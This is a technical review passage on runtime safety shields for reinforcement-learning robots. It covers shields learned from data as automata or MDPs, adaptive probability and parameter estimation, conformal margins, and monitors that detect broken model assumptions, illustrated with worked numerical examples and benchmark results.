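AIREC completed the transfer with two wheelchair placements, but the same recorded motion sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A simulator fitted exactly to one successful run would therefore have mispredicted others. A shield's disturbance set has to include this variation, and measuring it requires repeated runs on the robot.

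## Learning the shield's automaton from operating data

Fitting a braking rate assumes that distance and speed are the quantities that matter, which engineers sometimes don't know. For example, a robot may behave differently after crossing a wet patch, even though no variable in the shield model records the patch. Automata learning infers the states themselves from recorded sequences of actions and observations. The basic idea is to treat two situations as the same state unless the records show that the same actions lead to different results.

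Waga and colleagues use this idea in what they call dynamic shielding. Training begins without a model of the system. While the policy learns, the software learns a model from the same data and regularly rebuilds the shield from that model.

### From recorded runs to a safety game

Each step of a record contains the controller's action, the environment's observed behavior, and the resulting output. For the water tank, these are the valve command, the litres that flowed in and out, and an output such as "low", "safe" or "high". The software first arranges the records as a prefix tree. The root represents the start of every run, and two runs share a path until their inputs differ. This tree is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output for each input. But it has a separate state for every recorded history, so it can't predict outputs for histories that aren't in the records.

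RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm from 1993, generalises from the tree by merging states. It goes through them from the shortest history to the longest and tries to merge each one with a state it has already kept. Merging two states also forces their successors to merge. If this would give some state two different outputs for the same input, the algorithm rejects the merge and tries the next kept state. If no merge works, it keeps the state. The finished machine reproduces every recorded output and also predicts the outcome of untried sequences, so a shield can block an action in a situation where that action has never caused a crash.

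The learned machine then replaces the hand-written model in the safety game, which the software solves as before. Waga and colleagues found that this did not work well with the original algorithm, so they made two changes.

One concerns merging. RPNI merges states whenever no record contradicts the merge, and early in training there are few records to contradict anything. The variant therefore demands positive support. Two states can merge only if the records contain a shared continuation from both, with the same inputs and outputs, that is longer than a threshold called MinDepth. If $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length of an episode and $\bar L$ the mean length so far, the formula simplifies to

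$$\text{MinDepth} = \min\left(\frac{\lceil L_{\max}-\bar L\,\rceil}{\bar L},\ 5\right)$$

In a simulated driving task with episodes of up to 45 steps, a mean length of 9 gives a threshold of 4. When the mean rises to 30, the threshold falls to 0.5, so a single shared step is enough for a merge. Short episodes usually mean that the agent still fails often, so merging requires more shared steps at first and fewer as the agent survives longer.

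The other change lets the learner try actions that have no record. In the standard game, an action without any transition offers no way of staying safe, so the shield would block it. Waga and colleagues send every unrecorded transition to an extra state that counts as safe. The shield still blocks actions with a recorded violation, because a single bad response from the environment is enough to lose the game.

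### A wrong merge worked by hand

Suppose a robot stands directly in front of a wall, with an open aisle to its left, and can either drive forward or turn left. The records contain two short runs. In one, the robot drove forward and hit the wall. In the other, it turned left without incident, and the run ended there.

The original RPNI checks whether the state after the left turn can merge with the starting state. The data contain no record of what happens after the turn, so nothing contradicts the merge. In the merged model, turning left leads back to the same state, and driving forward from that state hits the wall. The shield therefore blocks "forward" both before and after the turn, and the robot can only keep turning. Because the robot never drives forward after the turn, it never produces the record that would correct the error.

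With the stricter rule, the two states stay separate because they share no recorded continuation. "Forward" after the turn is therefore an unseen action, which the shield allows. The robot drives into the aisle, and the record of that move rules out the merge from then on.

If the wall and the aisle are swapped, the way ahead is open and the wall is on the left. The records show one safe move forward and one safe left turn. The original algorithm merges all the states and predicts that driving forward is also safe after the turn. The stricter rule avoids this false prediction but still allows the move because the records don't include it. Either way, the robot hits the wall once before a shield can block the action. The stricter rule therefore reduces over-blocking but does not prevent the first violation.

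Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned machine covers every sequence the real system can produce and gives the right outputs. A hand-written model has to meet the same condition. The data will eventually be sufficient if the learner tries every allowed action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. The theorem does not limit how many violations can occur before then. It also assumes that the system responds deterministically once the controller and the environment have acted.

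### Seven simulated benchmarks

The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, each with 100,000 to 500,000 training steps and 30 repetitions. To satisfy the determinism assumption, Waga and colleagues removed all randomness that the shield could not observe as an action of the environment. They compared the learned shield with ordinary reinforcement learning and with safe padding, an earlier method by Hasanbeig and colleagues. Safe padding also learns a model during training, but it never merges observations and keeps the agent away from areas where an action might cause a violation. The table gives mean values per training run.

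| Task | Episodes with a violation: no shield | Safe padding | Learned shield | Running time in minutes: no shield | Safe padding | Learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | 31 | 32 | 101 |
| Grid with two robots | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | 3 | 25 | 76 |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | 14 | 82 | 168 |
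| Sidewalk robot | 374 | 428 | 273 | 13 | 29 | 107 |
| Car racing | 180 | 141 | 42 | 128 | 278 | 209 |

The learned shield had the fewest violations in every task, but the reduction ranged from over 99% for the taxi to 12% for the self-driving car. In the sidewalk task, results varied so much between repetitions that the difference from using no shield could be chance. The self-driving car still crashed about once every 35 steps. Its position and heading are continuous, so histories that look alike in the shield's coarse grid may need different treatment. This probably limited how much the shield could learn from one crash about others.

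Safe padding was little better than no shield in most tasks. Waga and colleagues explain that the method counts a state as unsafe if even one action there is harmful. It therefore often finds no safe action, and the agent then explores as if it had no shield.

Merging also had a drawback in the grid with two robots, where the finished policies avoided violations in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for policies trained without a shield, and earned less reward. The researchers suspect that the shield blocked useful exploration by generalising too far from earlier failures, as in the example with the aisle. For the taxi, by contrast, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%.

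The learned shield added between five minutes and two and a half hours to a training run, mostly because the software has to compare many pairs of states before merging them. This delay is acceptable in simulation, and a physical robot could rebuild its model overnight.

### Learning when outcomes are random

A robot that brakes twice from the same speed may stop in two different places. If the shield cannot observe the cause, the records contain two outputs for the same inputs, and RPNI cannot build a machine that reproduces both. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) allows for this randomness by learning an MDP instead of a Mealy machine.

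They first reduce each observation to a label that contains only what matters for safety. In their grid worlds, the learner knows its exact coordinates, but the label gives only the type of terrain and the sides on which there is a pit. Two distant tiles can therefore share a label, so experience on one can inform the shield on the other. The labels also build a good deal of prior knowledge into the shield, since someone had to decide that terrain and neighbouring pits matter.

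IOALERGIA, the learning algorithm, comes from Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*. It also starts from a prefix tree, but it records how many runs passed along each branch. Two nodes can merge if they have the same label, their outcomes after every action are statistically similar, and the same holds for all their successors. Suppose the runs took an action $n_1$ times at one node and $n_2$ times at the other, and a certain label followed $f_1$ and $f_2$ times. The test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, accepts the pair if

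$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{\varepsilon}}$$

where ε sets the strictness of the test. After merging, the algorithm adds up the counts and divides them to obtain probabilities.

As in RPNI, two nodes are treated as compatible unless there is evidence that they differ, and small samples provide little evidence. Suppose an action never caused a crash in 1,000 tries at one node but caused four in ten tries at another. With ε = 0.05, the test allows a difference of up to 0.47, so the nodes can merge. The action's estimated crash probability in the merged state is then 4/1,010, or 0.4%, so a shield with a 5% risk limit allows the action even at the second node, where it causes a crash about 40% of the time.

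The same test can also make the shield block too much. If the action crashed in none of 100 tries at one node and in 25 of 100 at the other, the difference of 0.25 is within the limit of 0.27, so the nodes are merged. The merged crash probability is 12.5%, and the shield blocks the action even at the node where it never crashed. A larger ε makes the test stricter, but the model then has more states and less data for each.

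A model checker is software that computes the probability that a model satisfies a formula. Here it uses the learned MDP to compute, for each state and action, the highest achievable probability of avoiding the pits for the next two steps. The shield allows an action if this probability is at least 0.95 times that of the safest action in the same state. The computation uses a single estimate of each probability in the MDP, without the intervals that protect the shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues when data are scarce.

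### When the learned shield helped

Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 grid worlds, covering three types of map in eight sizes. Some tiles were slippery and could send the robot in an unintended direction. Training consisted of 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes each. The first round had no effective shield. After each round, the software learned a new MDP from all the records so far and built a new shield from it. Changing the shield only between rounds avoided the complications of replacing it during a run. The researchers repeated every experiment 30 times.

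In the zigzag maps, the direct path to the goal crosses slippery tiles next to pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest maps, but it helped from the fourth size up. There, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while the unshielded ones took about twice as long. In the two largest maps, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. But the shielded agents' results varied more between repetitions, and in the largest map their number of violations still differed widely at the end of training.

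The wall maps, where the robot must get around walls and pits, showed a similar pattern with less variation. In the largest one, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents did not do so within 30,000.

In the slippery-shortcut maps, the shield had almost no effect at any size. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the pits were farther from the best paths there, so the agents learned to avoid them without help.

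The researchers also compared the size of each learned model with that of its wall map. On the three smallest maps, the model had slightly more states than the map had tiles, and the shield did not help. On the larger maps, the model had fewer states than the map had tiles, and the shield's benefit grew with the difference. The researchers conclude that a learned shield is useful when the safety-relevant part of a problem is much simpler than the whole. That is plausible, but larger maps are also harder for an unshielded agent, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

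A model can have more states than its map has tiles because several tiles share a label. The same action may lead to different outcomes from the same label, depending on which tile the robot is on. The algorithm then has to distinguish these cases by their histories, which adds states.

### Untried actions during and after training

The records never cover every action in every state, so the shield needs an assumption about untried actions. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action leaves the learned MDP in its current state and so doesn't change the robot's safety. This keeps untried actions available and lets the agent collect the missing data. For permanent use after training, they propose assuming instead that every untried action leads to a violation. In the aisle example, the training shield would let the robot drive forward after the left turn, but the final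 shield would block the move unless the records showed what happens.

The switch exists because trying an untested action is useful only while the system can still learn from it. After training, the action is still risky, but its result no longer improves the policy. Waga and colleagues focus on safety during training and do not include such a switch, so an engineer who wanted to keep their shield afterwards would have to add one.

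The relative threshold leaves a gap even in the pessimistic version. In a state where the robot has never tried any action, every action has a safety value of zero. The threshold, 0.95 times the best value, is then also zero, so every action passes. The shield usually steers the robot away from such states because its two-step lookahead shows that they lead to a presumed violation. But if the robot enters one anyway, it has no protection unless the designer adds a fallback action such as stopping.

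### What a physical robot would add

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published physical-robot trial of a shield built by automata learning. In the closest work on a robot arm, *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) uses similar state merging to infer from demonstrations what task a person wants done, rather than to learn the shield's model. After nine demonstrations, a Franka Panda arm built a small arch out of blocks.

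One of their grid-world tests shows how merging can erase a safety rule. The robot had to reach a charging station but was not allowed to charge while wet. From five demonstrations, the algorithm learned an automaton that required the robot to dry off before charging. With a setting that allowed more merging, the same demonstrations produced an automaton that required only reaching the charger. Watanabe and colleagues prevented this by writing the safety rule as a formula and rejecting any merge that would break it. They could do this because they already knew the rule, but an engineer who doesn't know how a robot skids can't write such a formula, so the data has to include skids.

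The agent therefore has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent others, as Tappler and colleagues acknowledge. In the fourth zigzag map, even the shielded agents kept falling into pits for thousands of episodes. The self-driving car's 5,662 crashes were harmless in simulation, but no one would accept them on a real vehicle. A robot could instead learn from milder events, such as touching a soft barrier or coming within 20 cm of a wall. The learned shield would then prevent those events, and how well it prevented real collisions would depend on how well those events predict collisions.

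Training also requires many resets. In both the water tank and the grid worlds, the learned model has to start each episode in a known state. If a person needed one minute to return a robot to its starting position, the resets for a single training run of 30,000 episodes would take 500 hours.

Labels can also be wrong, and Mao and colleagues noted in 2012 that observations are often noisy. A learned shield works out its current state from the sequence of labels since the start of the run, so one wrong label can put it in the wrong state, where it may allow actions meant for a different situation. If the perception software mislabelled 1% of steps, independently of one another, about 87% of 200-step runs would contain at least one error. Wrong labels in the training data can also cause equivalent states to be treated as different, or make a hazard look like a rare accident.

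*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a 2022 survey, lists two further requirements for shields on physical systems: real-time decisions, and models identified from data when the dynamics are partly unknown. Looking up an action in a finished automaton is fast, so the slow merging of states could run in the background. Continuous sensor readings are harder to handle because automata need a finite set of labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2025) avoids automata and uses a contrastive autoencoder, a neural network that learns to tell safe from unsafe combinations of state and action.

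Collecting violations in a simulator and then continuing to learn on the hardware would spare the robot, but neither algorithm handles this well as it stands. RPNI cannot reproduce records in which the simulator and the robot respond differently to the same inputs. IOALERGIA can, but it pools the counts, so 1,000 harmless simulated stops and ten real stops with four collisions again give a risk of 0.4%. The robot's data would need more weight than the simulator's, and neither study tested how much more. When the possible transitions are already known, as Brorholt and colleagues assume, the software can skip merging and learn only the probabilities.

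## Updating probabilities and physical parameters from operating data

Engineers often know which outcomes an action can have but not how likely each one is. For example, they may know that a robot turning on a smooth floor will either stay on its path or slip, but not the probability of a slip. They can then keep the shield model's states and transitions and estimate the probabilities from the robot's operating data. The same approach works for a physical law with an unknown constant, such as a formula for braking distance when the floor's friction coefficient hasn't been measured.

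### Re-estimating probabilities at intervals

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, update a shield in this way while it operates. They apply it to traffic lights in a simulator called SUMO, where the shield can override the commands of an existing controller. Each state of the shield's MDP records the queue on every road and the controller's latest command. After each step, the software multiplies the weight $\alpha_j$ of every possible next state by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. Dividing by the total gives the estimated probability:

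$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \lambda\alpha_j + \mathbf{1}[\text{next state is } j] \qquad\qquad \hat T_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

Every 500 simulated seconds, the software computes a new shield from the current estimates. In one test, traffic at a crossing shifted until 65% of the cars came from one direction, while the controller kept switching every 20 seconds. The shield reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. Because the shield minimises an average penalty for unequal queues and interventions, this result is evidence that it improves traffic flow but not that it improves safety.

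The factor λ determines how quickly old data fade. In the long run the weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), so with the λ of 0.3 used in the main tests, each estimate is based on the equivalent of 1.4 observations, which is far too few to estimate the probability of a rare hazard. One isolated slip would raise a robot's estimated slip probability to 70%, and after three more trials without a slip the estimate would fall to about 2%.

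### From counts to intervals

The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues keeps all observations at full weight. For each state and action, it counts the trials, $N$, and the times each outcome followed, $n$. Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of turning these counts into probabilities.

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation gives a single number. For an action with $k$ possible outcomes, it is

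$$\hat p = \frac{n + w - 1}{N + k(w-1)}$$

where $w$ sets how strongly the estimate starts out from equal probabilities. With $w$ = 1, it is simply the observed share.

The PAC (probably approximately correct) estimator uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around the estimate. The interval contains the true probability with confidence of at least 1 − δ:

$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

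The third method, linearly updating intervals (LUI), starts from an assumed interval $[l,u]$ and treats it as if it were worth $m$ earlier trials:

$$\left[\frac{m\,l+n}{m+N},\ \frac{m\,u+n}{m+N}\right]$$

If the data contradict a limit of the current interval, the method uses a smaller $m$, which gives the new data more weight. LUI intervals narrow quickly but have no statistical guarantee. All three estimates approach the true probabilities if the robot tries every action often enough.

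Suppose a robot has made the same turn 200 times and slipped six times, a rate of 3%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of √(ln 40/400), or 9.6 percentage points, so the slip probability could be anywhere from 0 to 12.6%. A robust shield with a 5% limit therefore blocks the turn. The shield allows the turn only when the half-width falls to 2 points, which takes about 4,600 trials at the same slip rate. At ten seconds per trial, that is almost 13 hours of driving for one action in one state.

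The other estimators need far less data. The table uses $w$ = 10 and $m$ = 10, as in the experiments, and an initial LUI interval that covers almost all of [0, 1].

| Estimator | Slip probability after 6 slips in 200 trials | Trials until the turn passes a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 6.9% | about 400 |
| LUI | 2.9 to 7.6% | about 475 |
| PAC | 0 to 12.6% | about 4,600 |

The PAC estimator needs so much data in large part because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't take into account that slips are rare. An exact binomial interval also has a 95% guarantee, but for the same 200 trials it runs from 1.1 to 6.4%. With 15 slips in 500 trials, its upper limit would be 4.9%, and the turn would pass.

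A whole model needs more data than a single action because all its intervals have to be correct at once. The PAC estimator therefore divides the permitted error δ among all uncertain transitions. With a total δ of 10% and 5,000 uncertain transitions, an interval half-width of 2 percentage points requires about 14,400 trials of each action in each state. The formula does not divide δ among successive updates, so the stated confidence applies to each update separately. If the software recomputes the shield after every batch of data, an action can pass by luck at any of the updates.

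### Learning the shield and the policy together

The algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues develops a policy, a model and a shield from the same data. At the start there are no transition counts, so the software computes the first shield from prior assumptions alone. The robot trains for 1,000 episodes under that shield while the software logs every transition. The software then re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield, and training continues. By default, the experiments used a robust shield with LUI intervals, a 5% risk limit and a lookahead of 100 steps.

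The researchers tested the method in five simulated environments and repeated each configuration 100 times. In one, an aircraft avoids another that changes altitude at random. In the others, an ant walks around a predator, a robot crosses ground with sinkholes, a traveller chooses between two roads, and a craft collects checkpoints near a gravity well. For comparison, they trained agents without a shield and agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

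In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as few violations during training as the shield that used the true probabilities. The initial adaptive shield rarely found an action that met the limit, so it almost always used its fallback rule. One or two updates usually fixed this, but the aircraft task needed more because the other plane's random movements took longer to learn, and the robust PAC shield's intervals sometimes never became narrow enough.

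Robust estimates did not always produce safer policies. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. This narrowed the intervals along that route, while rarely visited states kept wide intervals and therefore looked more dangerous. Later shields kept the agent on that route even where a safer one may have existed. Optimistic shields let it explore the alternatives.

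More frequent updates did not reliably help either. The table shows the probability that an episode under the final policy was unsafe.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Ant and predator | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 7.8% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% |

An early update can commit the agent to a route before it has tried others, which may explain the aircraft results. The trend is reversed in the gravity task, but the safest policies there also earned little reward. The average reward was −2.3 with updates every 250 episodes and 12.9 with updates every 2,000. An agent in that task can end an episode early by leaving, and the frequently updated shields probably made it leave before reaching the riskier checkpoints.

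In the gravity task, lengthening the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. In the task with two roads, each road takes 100 steps, and the more rewarding one carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. The agent took the risky road with every tested lookahead up to 75 steps, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With lookaheads of 100 steps or more, it switched to the safe road and had no unsafe episodes. If the risk were spread evenly along the risky road, about 32% of runs would fail within 75 steps, and the shield would have blocked that choice. Most of the danger must therefore appear near the end of the road, and better probability estimates cannot correct for a hazard beyond the lookahead.

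### Exploring outside the shield

A robust shield blocks untried actions as well as dangerous ones, so it can stop the robot from collecting the data needed to relax the shield. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by having the agent bypass the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including forbidden ones. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once it had one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in the ant and gravity tasks.

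In simulation, unshielded exploration causes only a few extra violations. A physical robot that receives five commands a second would carry out an unshielded random command every four seconds on average, and a 20-step episode would have a 64% chance of including at least one. This is a problem because the method's designers intend it for situations without a simulator, where violations have serious consequences. On hardware, an engineer could apply a second, fixed shield to every command, such as one based on the worst-case braking distance to the wall, and let exploration bypass only the learned limits.

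The method also assumes that the probabilities never change. Suppose a robot has slipped in 300 of 10,000 turns, and cleaners then leave the floor so slick that the robot slips in 20% of turns. After 100 more turns, the combined record is 320 slips in 10,100 turns. The upper limit of the 95% Hoeffding interval is 4.5%, so a robust shield with a 5% limit still allows the turn. Discounting old data, as Pranger and colleagues do, would reveal the change sooner, but it also gives less weight to the trials that make the interval narrow.

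### Narrowing the bounds on a physical quantity

Counting treats every state separately, so 200 turns at one spot provide no information about the next spot. If a single property such as friction affects the whole floor, estimating that property uses the data much more efficiently.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) derives shields from formal proofs and updates them using operating data. The model contains unknown quantities, and the rule for allowed commands depends on bounds for those quantities. As the robot gathers information, the software can tighten the bounds, which makes the shield less cautious. In the main example, a train controller chooses an acceleration between full braking and full power.

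For the robot and the wall, such a rule would require a distance of at least $v^2/(2b_{\min})$, where $b_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the braking rate. The same safety proof covers every $b_{\min}$ that does not exceed the true rate, so it does not have to be redone when the bound changes. If measurements raise $b_{\min}$ from 1.2 to 1.4 m/s², the required distance at 1.0 m/s falls from 0.417 to 0.357 m. The designers do not guarantee when a useful observation will arrive, and a robot that never brakes hard may never get one. The shield remains safe in the meantime, provided each new bound is correct.

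### Inferring hidden parameters during a run

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, replace the physical formula with a learned model. They consider robots whose mass, friction or other properties change from one episode to the next without any sensor measuring them. Before deployment, they train a function encoder, a set of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ that serve as building blocks for many possible dynamics. The predicted next state is a weighted sum of their outputs:

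$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

During a run, the networks stay fixed and only the weights $b_i$ change. The software finds them by least squares from recent transitions, which is fast because it only has to invert a $k \times k$ matrix. The weights summarise how the robot currently responds, but they are not estimates of the friction or mass. The policy receives them as an extra input.

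The shield first checks the robot's distance to the nearest hazard and lets the policy act freely if that distance is large enough. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and subtracts a margin for prediction error. It then picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that still clear the hazard. If none of them do, the shield takes the one with the best score.

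Conformal prediction, which Scarbro and colleagues used for camera images, sets the margin. The basic method takes $t$ recent prediction errors and uses the one with rank ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the bound Γ. With 100 errors and δ = 2%, this is the second largest. For a simple distance measure, the shield subtracts 2Γ because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may each be wrong by Γ. If Γ is 2 cm, an action must keep the robot more than 4 cm from the hazard in the prediction.

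The basic method assumes that old and new errors are interchangeable, which is false for a moving robot whose situation keeps changing. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. Its standard rule adjusts the error level $\delta_t$ used to compute Γ after every prediction:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta\,(\delta - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded Γ and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. With a target of 2%, one miss widens the margin as much as 49 successful predictions narrow it, so the long-run share of misses settles near 2%. Several misses in a row could still happen just after the robot drives onto a slippery patch.

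### What the theorem promises

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of steps with a violation:

$$\text{violation rate} \le \delta + \bar\varepsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\barε$ is the long-run share of steps in which no action passes the shield's test. The proof assumes that prediction errors stay within Γ with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the shield samples enough actions to find a safe one if it exists. With δ = 2% and $\barε$ = 0, up to 20 steps in every 1,000 may break the rule. If no action passes in 5% of steps, the bound rises to 6.9%. The theorem does not limit $\barε$, so it cannot certify a robot in advance.

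This gap matters because the shield usually predicts only one or two steps, since errors accumulate over longer predictions. In the experiments, the full check began at a distance of 0.275. If a robot used that value in metres and approached a wall at 1.0 m/s on a floor that allows braking at 1.4 m/s², it would need 0.357 m to stop. Even if the shield braked fully at that distance, the robot would hit the wall at about 0.48 m/s. The theorem would still hold, because steps without a passing action count towards $\barε$.

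For the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield also uses no conformal margin, because the software is still collecting errors. The shield therefore has the least protection against wrong predictions when it has the least data about the robot's current dynamics. A real robot could move slowly under a fixed worst-case shield during this period.

Kwon and colleagues ran experiments with two simulated robots from the Safe-Gym benchmark, a simple point robot and a car, in four tasks each. They varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. They trained with values from 0.3 to 1.7, then tested with values from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 and additional obstacles. They trained each policy with three random seeds and tested it for 100 episodes. The full method combined the shield with a training objective that steers the policy away from actions with high expected safety costs.

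The combination achieved low violation rates and competitive rewards across the test tasks, even though the six rival methods were given the true hidden parameters. Two of those rivals also had few violations but earned less reward. The shield alone also helped, but generally less than the combination. The full check ran when the robot was near a hazard, which was in 7 to 29% of steps, so this share does not measure how many of the policy's original choices were unsafe. The whole method added 5 to 45% to the running time. Kwon and colleagues have tested it only in simulation and name physical robots as future work.

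### Adjusting the shield's priorities instead of its model

A shield can also adapt without learning anything new about the robot. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, start from a shield based on model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first. The conventional version keeps a minimum distance from each of the four nearest obstacles as a strict rule. Such a shield often fails to find a valid plan in cluttered spaces. Dawood and colleagues replace the rule with a cost and minimise

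$$\|a_{\text{policy}}-a_0\|^2_{R_0} + \sum_{k\ge1}\|a_k\|^2_{R} + \sum_i \frac{\omega_i}{\text{dist}_i}$$

The first term penalises changes to the policy's command, the second penalises large later commands, and the third penalises closeness to obstacles. A second learning agent, the supervisor, continually adjusts the obstacle weights $\omega_i$ and the weights $R_0$ for matching the policy's speed and turning rate. It receives a large penalty for a collision or a stuck robot and smaller penalties for overriding the policy far from obstacles. The supervisor receives no information about the goal. When the researchers added that information, the supervisor explored more and caused more collisions.

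Dawood and colleagues trained the agents for a million steps in three PyBullet environments of increasing difficulty, with three random seeds. The conventional shield had no collisions but reached the fewest goals. The adjustable shield reached more goals with almost no collisions, while some methods without a shield had up to 200. They rank the methods by goals reached per collision and count zero collisions as one to avoid dividing by zero. The ranking therefore doesn't reward the conventional shield for preventing the last collision, although on a real robot preventing that collision matters more than reaching a few extra goals.

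The trained agents also ran on a ROSbot XL, a wheeled robot with a laser scanner, at five commands a second. The robot drove to several goals, and the weights rose as it approached obstacles. The demonstration included no collision counts or comparison with another shield. The planning model stayed the same throughout. It assumes that the robot reaches any commanded speed instantly, so a robot moving at 1.0 m/s can stop without travelling any distance. The supervisor may have learned to compensate by keeping the robot farther from obstacles, but it learned how much distance to keep in simulation, with simulated brakes and a simulated floor.

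## Detecting broken assumptions and replacing a shield in operation

The wall shield with the 0.417 m limit assumes that full braking always achieves a deceleration of at least 1.2 m/s². Its guarantee no longer holds on a floor that allows only 1.1 m/s². Re-estimating a probability can take hundreds of trials, so a robot also needs a quick way to detect events that its shield model rules out. It then needs a plan for operating until it has a valid shield again.

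### Comparing each step with the model

A monitor can run this check after every control step. It takes the last state $x$, the command $u$ and the new state $x'$, and tests whether

$$x' \in \{f(x,u,w) : w \in W\}$$

If no permitted disturbance explains $x'$, the observed transition falls outside the model. For a shield computed from a finite game, the monitor tests whether the game contains that transition. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, apply the same test to written assumptions. Their software translates each assumption into a logical formula, and a solver checks the formula against every observed step. For example, if the assumption is that an obstacle in the walkway stays there, observing it in the aisle triggers the alarm.

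Sensor error can delay the alarm until after a collision. On the 1.1 m/s² floor, a tenth of a second of full braking slows the robot by 0.11 m/s, while the model predicts 0.12 to 0.20 m/s. If each speed reading can be off by ±0.02 m/s, the 0.01 m/s shortfall could be measurement error. A monitor that compares two readings and never raises a false alarm may need up to 0.8 s of braking to detect the fault. A robot that starts braking 0.417 m from the wall hits it after 0.65 s. A brake test in open space would reveal the same fault without a collision.

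A monitor can't detect some broken assumptions. If a robot only cruises, the monitor gets no data about whether its brakes work as assumed. If a probabilistic model gives an action a 3% chance of slipping, ten slips in a row are still possible under the model, so the monitor has to compare the frequency of slips with the predicted probability instead of checking single steps. And no recording can refute the assumption that a doorway eventually clears, because it may still clear later.

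### One glitch or a lasting change

A single forbidden transition disproves an assumption that was supposed to always hold, but the cause may be a bad reading or a brief disturbance. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) calls temporary violations glitches and discusses how many a controller can tolerate. In its example, one assumption is that a delivery robot's position always changes as commanded. The designers expected a controller to tolerate one glitch, but the analysis found that it could tolerate five, which pointed to a gap in the specification. With an extra guarantee, the number fell to one, because the goal is one cell away from an obstacle. *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) also relaxes assumptions in advance, aiming for a controller that recovers from a temporary failure within a bounded time.

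A monitor can also wait for repeated alarms, but it then responds more slowly. Suppose 1% of readings are wrong, independently of one another, and the robot takes five readings a second. If the monitor acted on every alarm, it would respond falsely every 20 seconds on average. Waiting for three alarms within five steps reduces this to about one false response every nine hours. But after a real change, the third alarm comes at least 0.4 s after the first, and at 1.0 m/s the robot travels 0.4 m in that time. It therefore makes sense to slow down at the first alarm, which is easy to undo, and to change the model only after several.

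### Outside the new winning region

Suppose the monitor establishes the true braking rate while the robot is 0.43 m from the wall and moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot is inside the old winning region, which requires 0.417 m at that speed, but outside the new one, which requires 0.455 m. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall at about 0.23 m/s, and no replacement shield can prevent the collision.

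Before a handover, the system must therefore check that the current state lies in the new shield's winning region, taking into account any commands still on their way to the motors. Switching to a more cautious shield can leave the robot outside that region, because a larger disturbance set can shrink the winning region but never enlarge it. If the new shield is less cautious and enforces the same safety rule, the robot is always inside the new region. A robot could make every handover safe by staying inside the stricter region from the start, but it would give up the freedom that the less cautious shield was meant to allow.

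Computing the replacement also takes time. The driving-simulator shield for an intersection with a three-step delay took 167 s to compute, and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s would cover 167 m in that time. Engineers can avoid the wait by computing shields for several braking rates beforehand, but only for changes they have anticipated.

In the example of the robot and the wall, stopping the robot solves both problems. At zero speed, the required distance $v^2/(2b)$ is zero for every braking rate $b$, so the robot is inside all of these winning regions and can wait there until the computation finishes.

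### Stopping, falling back and changing the task

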